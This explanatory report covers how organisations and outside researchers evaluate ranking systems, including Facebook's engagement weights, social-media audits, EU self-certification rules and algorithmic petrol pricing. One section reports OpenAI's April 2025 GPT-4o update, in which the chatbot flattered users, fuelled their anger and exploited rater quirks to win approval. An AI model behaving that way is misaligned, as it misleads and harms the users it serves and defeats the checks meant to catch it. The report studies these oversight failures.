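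Measuring slow responses requires a long-running *holdout*, a small group that stays on the old system after everyone else has moved. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a platform where creators upload over 4 million videos a day. A rise in the number of active creators was hard to see in any single experiment because habits change gradually, so the platform measured it in a long-term combined experiment. To detect supply-side responses, the holdout has to consist of creators, since held-out viewers would see the same changed posts as everyone else. Even held-out creators may copy successful rivals, and they spend months on a system that the organisation believes is worse.

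### What creators did with more attention

Several published experiments have randomised creators. One of the largest ran on Twitter in September 2021. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) covers about 4.9 million users who tweeted during the experiment. For two weeks, Twitter multiplied the relevance scores of a random third of them by 16, so that their tweets appeared higher and more often in other people's feeds. The researchers then compared the two groups' behaviour over the next two weeks.

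Boosted users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 in the control group. The median was eight in both groups, so a small number of users received most of the gain. Afterwards, boosted users spent 1% more time on Twitter and wrote 1.7% more tweets.

The short-video platform that Hu and colleagues studied also ran a two-week creator-side test in spring 2022, with about 960,000 small creators. In *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022), Lada, Liu and colleagues describe how Facebook showed the posts of a random 2% of producers to more of their followers.

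| Experiment | Extra attention for treated creators | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter (Mummalaneni and colleagues) | 170% more likes, retweets and replies | 1.7% more tweets |
| Short-video platform (Hu and colleagues) | 266% more exposure | 5.9% more videos |
| Facebook (Lada and colleagues) | 26% more likes, 9% more comments | 0.19% more posts |

Creators produced more in all three experiments, but only slightly. Doubling the attention they got raised their output by about 1% or 2%, though views and likes are different kinds of attention. The short-video result still complicates the platform's viewer test. Viewers watched slightly more when the platform hid small creators, but small creators made more videos when more people saw them. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the general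 problem that a recommender that pursues relevance and explores little raises satisfaction in the short term but leaves the platform with a poorer pool of content later.

None of the three experiments tested a ranking that favours one kind of post. They promoted whatever a creator made, so they measured how much more people produce when they get attention, but showed little about what people would produce to get it. Style may change too. On Reddit, researchers gave awards at random to posts by 905 users, and *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* reports that recipients wrote more but explored less. Treated creators on the short-video platform replied to comments on their own videos 37% more often. Hu and colleagues count this as effort, but it could be gaming the ranking if the ranking rewards comments, or the creators may just have had more comments to answer.

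The Twitter result does not predict the effect of a full launch either. As Mummalaneni and colleagues point out, multiplying everyone's scores by 16 would leave the order of tweets unchanged, so nobody would gain. But a ranking that favours provocation can still create an incentive at full launch, even when the average gain in reach disappears. Creators cannot all gain reach at one another's expense, but each of them still loses reach by staying mild while the others become more provocative.

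### When the recommender responds too

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign by one of China's largest short-video platforms to encourage people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips reminding viewers that it was late. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once one clip had appeared. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from each of the treatment and control groups.

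Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.60% higher in the treatment group. Only 18.5% of that group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group. The effect on people who received one because of the boost must therefore have been much larger, and Luo and colleagues put it at 93% during the campaign. That is surprisingly large for a boost that changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a user's daily feed. But a fault in the randomisation is unlikely, because treated users who never opened the app in the small hours behaved just like their counterparts in the control group.

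Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign produced. Before the campaign, it rarely showed some users celebrity content, so it had little data on whether they liked it and no basis for showing them more. When the campaign boosted celebrity clips, users watched them, and the recommender used that viewing to estimate their tastes. It then kept showing them related videos after the boost ended. Over the next eight weeks, treated users' feeds contained a larger share of games, anime and sports, which tend to go with celebrity content, and a smaller share of books and cars.

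The effect on use is well established, but the mechanism is less certain. The researchers inferred the recommender's update from the feeds. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.58% in those eight weeks, while the share of games rose by 3.89%. Luo and colleagues doubt that habit explains the pattern, because habit would lead people to watch what they had watched before. But a new habit of staying up later could also shift the feed towards whatever people watch at night.

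This campaign failed at its purpose, but it would count as a success under a rule of launching whatever raises total use. A team that counted only the reminders it delivered would not have discovered the failure. The control group was also partly exposed to the campaign's effects, because treated users' behaviour feeds a recommender that serves everyone. Luo and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as lower bounds.

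### What only the organisation can do

Creators' responses are small on average and vary enormously from person to person, so measuring the average takes a very large experiment. Even with 4.9 million users, the Twitter estimate of 1.7% more tweets has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. With only 244 participants, as in the browser-extension study by Lam and colleagues, the margin would be about twice the average user's entire output. Hardly anyone but the platform can run a randomised experiment large enough.

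The organisation also has logs, which can show who saw each post, which version of the ranking was in use, and what the post's creator did next. Outside researchers get only what the organisation chooses to release. Mummalaneni and colleagues could not see who had engaged with whom on Twitter, so they had to assume that extra engagement spread at random. Hu and colleagues received rescaled figures, and the platform did not tell Luo and colleagues how large its boost was.

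This evidence is valuable even to people who distrust the organisation that produced it. Random assignment prevents the organisation from filling the treatment group with people who were going to do well anyway. Outsiders who obtain the results can also apply their own metric. A regulator concerned about sleep, for example, could judge the reminder experiment by late-night use without rerunning it.

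## How organisations approve their own systems

After an A/B test, an organisation still has to decide whether to launch the change, and it usually decides alone. The quality of the decision depends on who chose the metric, who reviewed the change, who could block it, and what the organisation recorded.

### From proposal to launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail the company's process for approving updates to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI published the account after that process had gone wrong.

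Staff test each proposed change for an update separately, combine the promising ones into a single candidate model, and train it partly by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and appeal to users, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Whoever sets the signals' relative weights largely decides what training rewards before any reviewer sees the update.

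Reviewers then examine the candidate in four ways:

| Review | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on maths, coding, chat and personality |
| Spot checks by experienced staff | How the model feels in use, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns |

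Of the reviews in place at the time of the April 2025 update, OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress. The company does not name the person or committee that made the final decision. For big launches, it published its safety tests in a document called a system card, while a smaller update might get only a release note.

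A call centre might approve a bonus for short calls in much the same way. The operations manager picks the target, an analyst tries it on one team, and a lawyer can stop it if it breaks employment law. The bonus will probably go ahead even if callers keep ringing back, unless someone has the power to stop it for that reason.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

During 2017, people commented on, liked and reshared Facebook posts less and less. In January 2018 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed, the personalised stream of posts where users spent most of their time, would favour interaction between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform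 a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents, describes a less public motive, which was staff's fear that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether if the decline continued.

The new metric was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article from the same year, describes how staff set its weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also analysed experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write in return. For the first half of 2018 they settled on these weights:

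| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The two accounts agree, except that Hagey and Horwitz put an RSVP at 30 points. A comment was significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The formula treated friendly and hostile comments the same. Ten angry comments from strangers earned 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points, as many as 300 likes from strangers.

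Facebook used those experiments to consider how people who post would respond to a new metric, something many platforms' tests leave out. But it predicted the number of posts people would write, not their content. The surveys seem to have left out content too. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the internal note on the weights did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. Before launch, the company also tried the metric at three strengths on a subset of users. As in other A/B tests on viewers, a publisher or political party would have had little reason to change its posts for a small part of its audience.

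The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that MSI had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz, citing a 2019 internal note, reports that time spent looking at the News Feed rose. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

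In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and so encouraged publishers to make more of them. One BuzzFeed list, about things that white people say, had received 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Its posts on animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher analysed Facebook's own data and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The same was true of many of the 13 other popular publishers and sites in the analysis. This was only a correlation, since a controversial story may attract both clicks and criticism. Even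 so, it meant that a publisher could gain by being controversial, and the researcher warned that some would do so at their audience's expense.

Two other Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 on how political parties had responded. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and explicitly attributed the shift to the algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

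These are the parties' own accounts, not a controlled measurement. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own posts, with no comparison group under the old ranking, and a party that campaigns negatively has a reason to blame Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz also cite the security firm Constella Intelligence, which measured a 43% rise in insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society. But that rise covers the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, and the clashes alone could have raised tempers. Facebook could have run a stronger test by keeping the old ranking in some countries and comparing the number of negative posts by parties there and elsewhere. Still, the parties were admitting something unflattering about themselves, and their accounts match what one would expect from the weights.

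Facebook's integrity team, whose job was to improve the quality of content, worked on several fixes. In April 2019 one data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Later the team concentrated on a part of the algorithm called downstream MSI, which promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing its influence on civic and health information helped to limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other content. According to her memo, he was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", even though MSI was the metric that had caused the problem.

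Facebook changed some of the weights. In 2020 it planned to stop counting deleted and single-character comments. It also planned to reduce the angry reaction, already cut to 1.5 points, to zero. According to a July 2020 proposal that Metz quotes, staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders. In August 2021 the company announced it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

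Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports a company spokesperson's reply that the change aimed to prioritise conversations between family and friends, that research found such engagement better for well-being than the alternative, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for the world's divisions, but it does not address the narrower charge that the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to be negative. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding that charge when he told the Journal that any optimisation "gets exploited or taken advantage of" in some ways, and that the integrity team existed to deal with this.

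### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are a proxy metric. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that several changes, each beneficial-looking on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

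This is not strictly an incentive effect, because a model, not a person, adapted to the reward, but it closely resembles gaming. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how sycophantic models may exploit quirks of their human raters, so that their responses look better without being better. An approval process that misses this in a model could easily miss similar behaviour in people.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new version of GPT-4o generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and OpenAI was researching related problems, but no evaluation in the approval process measured sycophancy. Outside studies of flattering chatbots show that it can be measured. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI approved the model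 on the basis of the evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' vague unease.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when the rollout began on Thursday 24 April. The rollout finished the next day. By Sunday, staff monitoring usage and feedback could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

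OpenAI admitted that launching had been "the wrong call" and on 2 May announced changes to its approval process. It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It would also add evaluations for sycophancy, give spot checks more weight, sometimes offer an early version to volunteers, and explain the known limitations of small updates as well as big ones. The change to the grounds for blocking a launch is probably the most important, because testers' unease was not previously a formal reason to stop one. But neither post gives outsiders a way to check whether OpenAI has since blocked a launch on these grounds.

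### Where the approvals broke down

An approval can fail in three ways, each needing a different remedy: nobody looks for an effect, people look for it with the wrong measure, or they find it and do not act.

OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before launch, although staff knew about the risk. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Facebook considered before its launch how publishers and political parties would change their posts. This failure is the easiest to correct. A list of the ways people could raise their score would surely have included starting an argument, an obvious way to get comments.

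Both companies also relied on measures that could not have revealed the problem. A feed full of arguments scores well when each comment adds 30 points, as does flattery when a test counts thumbs-up ratings. A larger test with the same measure would only have made the companies more confident. An approval needs at least one measure that the system is not designed to raise. Facebook's surveys of how users felt about their feeds were such a measure, and they gave an early sign of trouble.

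By April 2019, Facebook had evidence that its ranking rewarded negativity and that political parties were responding, so its later failure was mainly a failure to act. The same problem arises with Amazon's internal studies of warehouse injuries. Better measurement might have strengthened the integrity team's case, but Zuckerberg's stated condition concerned the downsides of a fix, not the quality of the evidence. OpenAI's testers are a borderline case because they had noticed that something was wrong but could not say what.

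### The case for internal approval

The best argument for letting organisations approve their own systems is that they know the most and can act the soonest. Hardly anyone outside Facebook could have compared comments with clicks across so many publishers. Political parties might not have told a regulator, let alone a journalist, what they told Facebook about how negative their campaigns had become. Confidentiality also lets staff write bluntly. The employee who compared Facebook's feed to fast food in a November 2018 memo might have been more careful if it had been meant for publication. OpenAI's testers had enough experience of the company's models to sense a change that the formal evaluations missed. An organisation that finds a problem before launch can also correct it before it hurts anyone.

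The two cases support much of this. OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the update before its public release. Within months of the launch, Facebook's data scientists found that users were less satisfied, about three years before newspapers reported it. Peretti, who supplied the explanation, was an outsider, but he wrote to Facebook privately and its researchers could test what he said. Both companies were better at detecting problems than the outcomes suggest, but they made worse decisions about what they found.

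The companies seem to have acted faster when a problem hurt them than when it hurt others. OpenAI withdrew a visibly embarrassing update in less than a week. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it would balance MSI with more video. It did much less when the apparent damage was to politics in Poland and Spain. Losing users hurts Facebook's business, whereas a nastier political debate may well have raised MSI. This explanation is an inference from a few episodes, but it fits the condition that Zuckerberg set in 2020.

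An independent reviewer with the same A/B results and no test for sycophancy might well have approved the GPT-4o update too. Independence would have mattered more at Facebook, where the evidence existed but the man who had to weigh it had made MSI the company's goal. These two well-known failures do not show how often internal approval fails, because the public seldom hears about the cases where it works and the organisation drops or repairs a change.

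### Self-certification in law

For some systems, the law prescribes how self-certification works. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, lists eight areas of high-risk use, which cover tasks such as hiring, monitoring workers, marking exams and assessing creditworthiness. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the current rules, under which the system's provider (usually its developer) follows an "internal control" procedure without an outside certifier in seven of the eight areas. In the eighth, biometrics, providers can also use internal control if they have applied the relevant official standards, according to VDE, a German technology and certification organisation.

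The procedure itself takes up less than a page of the Act, in an annex entitled *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. The provider has to:

1. verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements;
2. examine its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets them;
3. verify that the design process, and the arrangements for monitoring the system after launch, are consistent with that documentation.

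The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and keeps the declaration available to the authorities for ten years. In most areas it also registers the system in an EU database. A provider can instead conclude that a system whose use is on the list is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. It must then document this assessment before launch and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

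No provider has had to follow this procedure yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments from July 2026, postponed the rules for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of official standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one of the standards, on quality management. Systems already in use when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

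Public authorities and some private organisations will also have to assess their own use of high-risk systems, through a fundamental rights impact assessment due to apply on the same timetable. The European Union has now allowed them to reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and the European Commission's AI Office has to provide a template questionnaire. These measures reduce the paperwork, but the agency that wants the system still answers the questions. A European welfare office with software like Ontario's could carefully consider how a wrong decision would affect claimants, yet overlook the reasons its own caseworkers have for entering false data.

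The internal-control route does little to prompt providers to look for incentive effects. The European Union's July amendments list bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, and vulnerability to attack among the risks that the high-risk rules address. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits people's responses to being scored. A conscientious provider could study those responses when monitoring the system after launch. But the Act requires a new conformity assessment only when someone substantially modifies the system, so it would not require one if workers found a new way to game an unchanged score.

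This procedure does not cover the two company cases, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include social-media rankings or general-purpose chatbots. It might not have helped anyway, because Facebook had documented its weights and how it chose them, and OpenAI had good test results. Checking either system against its documentation would not have revealed the problem.

The Commission can require outside assessment in the seven areas that now rely on internal control. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough qualified outside bodies to do the assessments. There will be almost no evidence on how well internal control works before December 2027.

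## Tests run from outside the organisation

Researchers outside an organisation can test its system without its cooperation, so the organisation can't narrow their question or withhold their findings. They can record what the system shows people, create accounts to probe it, or change what volunteers see. These methods can reveal what a system rewards and how its users respond. Creators and sellers are much harder to study from outside, and some of the best evidence on them comes from a market where the law requires sellers to report their prices.

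### Inferring what a ranking rewards

The simplest outside test is to record a ranking repeatedly and look for what the successful items have in common. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* with r/popular, a feed of trending posts from across the discussion site Reddit. Everyone sees the same list, so the researchers didn't have to imitate different kinds of user.

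Their program saved the top 100 posts every two minutes for 11 months from March 2022. They drew a random sample of 10,000 posts and worked out the age, votes and comments of each at every snapshot. They then fitted a statistical model that used these figures to predict whether a post in the top 50 would still be there two minutes later.

With the other factors held equal, a post with twice as many comments had 92% better odds of staying. A post with twice as many votes in the previous ten minutes had 161% better odds, and one twice as old had 39% worse odds. The corresponding changes in probability are smaller. For example, 92% better odds would raise a 90% chance of staying to 94.5%.

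The researchers also counted "undesired" comments, which a language model had flagged as toxic or someone, presumably a moderator, had removed. Doubling the share of these comments improved a post's odds of staying in the top 50 by less than 3%, and its odds of staying in the top ten by 17%. Starting a fight would therefore help keep a post near the top mostly by increasing the number of comments, and only a little by making them nastier.

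These findings are all correlations. Posts near the top get more comments partly because more people see them, so some of the activity that seems to cause a high rank is a result of it. One of the model's results is also hard to believe. Doubling a post's score (upvotes minus downvotes) was associated with 48% lower odds of staying. Reddit is unlikely to penalise popular posts, and Chan and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor influenced the result. A high score may indicate that a post is already past its peak.

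The audit did not track whether posters adapted. But Chan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gurjar and colleagues, which found that people whose posts went viral then posted more often and made their new posts more like the viral one.

### Scripted accounts and donated feeds

Most feeds differ from user to user, so in a *sock-puppet audit* researchers create accounts, script their behaviour and record what the system shows each one. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) completed 323 week-long runs for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Most accounts spent the first day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, and the next six days watching whatever TikTok's main feed recommended. A few neutral accounts skipped the first day.

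Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than accounts that started with Democratic videos. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan recommendations to Democratic accounts, compared with 5.8% for anti-Republican videos among those to Republican accounts.

The researchers tested whether popularity could explain the skew towards Republican videos. They built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had followed only visible measures such as likes, comments and follower counts, and the real skew was larger than these models predicted. They still could not tell whether the skew came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else. They could classify only the videos with transcripts, about a quarter of the recommendations.

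Scripted accounts also behave too predictably to pass for people. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had a language model control 1,120 accounts on X, formerly Twitter. Each account had one of 14 personas based on census and survey data, and the model decided which posts that persona would like or ignore and which authors it would follow. Among accounts with the same persona, the researchers varied one thing that X could see, such as the user's age. Since the persona's instructions stayed the same, any systematic difference between their feeds had to come from X's response to that signal.

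X's algorithmic feed showed these accounts more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed did. Changing the age, gender or location made little difference on average. It did seem to affect some personas, though in varying directions, and statistically significant effects were about twice as common as chance alone would produce. This is reasonable evidence that X responds to such signals for some users, but any one persona's result could easily be due to chance.

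Real users can instead donate a record of what they saw. Their feeds reflect years of behaviour, but few people volunteer, and those who do may be unusual. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that Twitter amplified far-left friends' messages to far-left participants by 21.8%. There were only 51 such participants, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 43%. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) point out in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* that volunteers also differ in many unrecorded ways, which makes it hard to tell which of their characteristics caused a difference in the feed.

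Volunteers can report things that a scripted account cannot, such as how a post made them feel. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) had Twitter users assess tweets that the engagement-based ranking had chosen for them and tweets from a chronological feed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary, and researchers often regard 0.2 as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users with how strongly X amplified each post.

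### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

To learn how people respond to a different ranking, researchers have to change the ranking those people see. A browser extension can do this by reordering a feed before it appears on screen. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) used one on X to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. Participants who saw fewer of these posts reported about five points less anger while using the feed, and those who saw more reported about five points more. The researchers detected no effect on emotions after the experiment ended, and no change in how often people visited X.

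*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of this kind. The test compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months from September 2024, a period that included the US presidential election. The team spent more than $400,000 on recruitment and contacted over 250,000 people. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and were included in the analysis.

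When a participant opened one of the three sites on a computer, the extension intercepted the first batch of posts and sent their text to the researchers' server. The server rearranged the batch according to the participant's randomly assigned group and returned it after half a second. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back in their original order, so a slower feed could not explain any difference between the groups.

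Three of the rankings came from a competition judged by academics. The organisers chose the two "bridging" rankings themselves. These used text classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which also paid part of the cost of testing them.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Change in affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Fall too small to rule out chance |
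| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones where liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Fall too small to rule out chance |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to value | Fall too small to rule out chance |
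| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied political leaning, up to 15% of what a user sees | −0.044 |

*Affective polarization* is the difference between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one. With all five rankings pooled, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. That would undo about two and a half years of the average rise in the United States over recent decades. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. They also trusted people in general slightly more, but the researchers found no significant change in well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

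Treated participants spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. If X had already tuned its feed to maximise time spent, an outsider's changes should have reduced it. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms don't necessarily face a trade-off between what is good for society and what is good for business. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those assigned to Add News or Challenging Stereotypes. Someone who values what users say about their feeds might reject those two rankings.

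The fall in polarization is small, and the statistical evidence for it is moderate. The team registered ten main outcomes in advance. Even if none of them had changed, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. But a small real effect seems more likely than none, because all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and two similar experiments found falls of 2.1 points and about 1 point on the same 100-point scale.

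The experiment measured only users' responses. Creators had no reason to change what they posted, as in a small A/B test on viewers. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a full launch to reduce polarization further, partly because creators would write more constructively to keep their reach.

That is plausible, but creators could also learn to game the classifiers. The team had planned to reward nuance but dropped the nuance classifier after discovering that it mostly detected long comments. On a platform that used it to rank posts, people could have gained reach by padding their comments, and a browser-extension experiment would not have revealed this.

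### Why other experiments found no effect

Academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to run earlier experiments on both platforms around the 2020 US election, and found no political effects. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one experiment with 23,377 consenting users, which reduced how much the treatment group saw from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics. Over three months, these sources supplied 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The reduction had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization.

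*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that moved users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

These results don't contradict the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, over four times the pooled effect that Stray and colleagues reported, but they could have missed an effect as small as 0.03 in 2020. The interventions also differed. Nyhan and colleagues showed people less from their own side, while the Challenge tested showing them fewer insults or more news.

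An experiment on X, run without the company's involvement, suggests another reason for caution about null results. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction. For example, these people gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and viewed Ukraine's president less favourably. The shift across all the questions on policy and current events was 0.12 standard deviations. But for people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on these opinions. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

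Gauthier and colleagues trace much of this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. People who switched away from it kept following the same accounts, so posts from those accounts stayed in their feeds. An evaluator who had only tested switching the algorithm off would have concluded that it had no political effect.

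People had chosen their original feed themselves, so the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Because the researchers worked without X's help, they had to rely mostly on participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and the sample was too small to compare many kinds of user.

### Natural experiments on sellers

Outsiders can sometimes study producers through a *natural experiment*, in which something other than the researcher changes conditions for some people at a known time or place. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) treats three updates to Facebook's ranking as natural experiments, including one in 2021 that made political news less visible. It fits a model to the period before each update, projects what would have happened without the update, and compares the projection with what users saw over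 the next one to four years. The projection takes the place of a control group, but it becomes harder to trust as the years pass, because elections and other events also affect how much people post about politics.

A better comparison is possible when some sellers adopt a system and others do not. In a 2020 paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations, which must by law report their price changes. Pricing software had become widely available there by mid-2017, but the economists had no record of which stations used it.

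The researchers used price data to infer which stations had adopted pricing software. For each station, they looked for a sudden, lasting shift in how often it changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time. Since a station might adopt the software because local conditions were already changing, they also used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to help separate the effect of the software from those conditions.

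Adoption raised profit margins by about 9% on average at stations with competitors nearby, but not at stations without any. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, and rose by 28% if both did. The increase took about a year to appear.

This study is persuasive because margins did not rise at stations without competitors. If the software only helped stations predict demand or cut waste, it should have raised margins there too. It more likely weakened competition. A station that cuts its price wins few customers from a rival whose software matches the cut within minutes, so once both stations use such software, neither has much to gain from cutting prices. The year's delay fits the idea that the algorithms, or the people who set them, learned this gradually. However, the researchers could not observe the software itself, and they will have misclassified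 some stations.

Testing a single station's software would not have revealed this effect, because it appeared only when competitors also adopted such software. An outsider could find it because the prices were on record. Social platforms publish no comparable record of the reach each creator gets.

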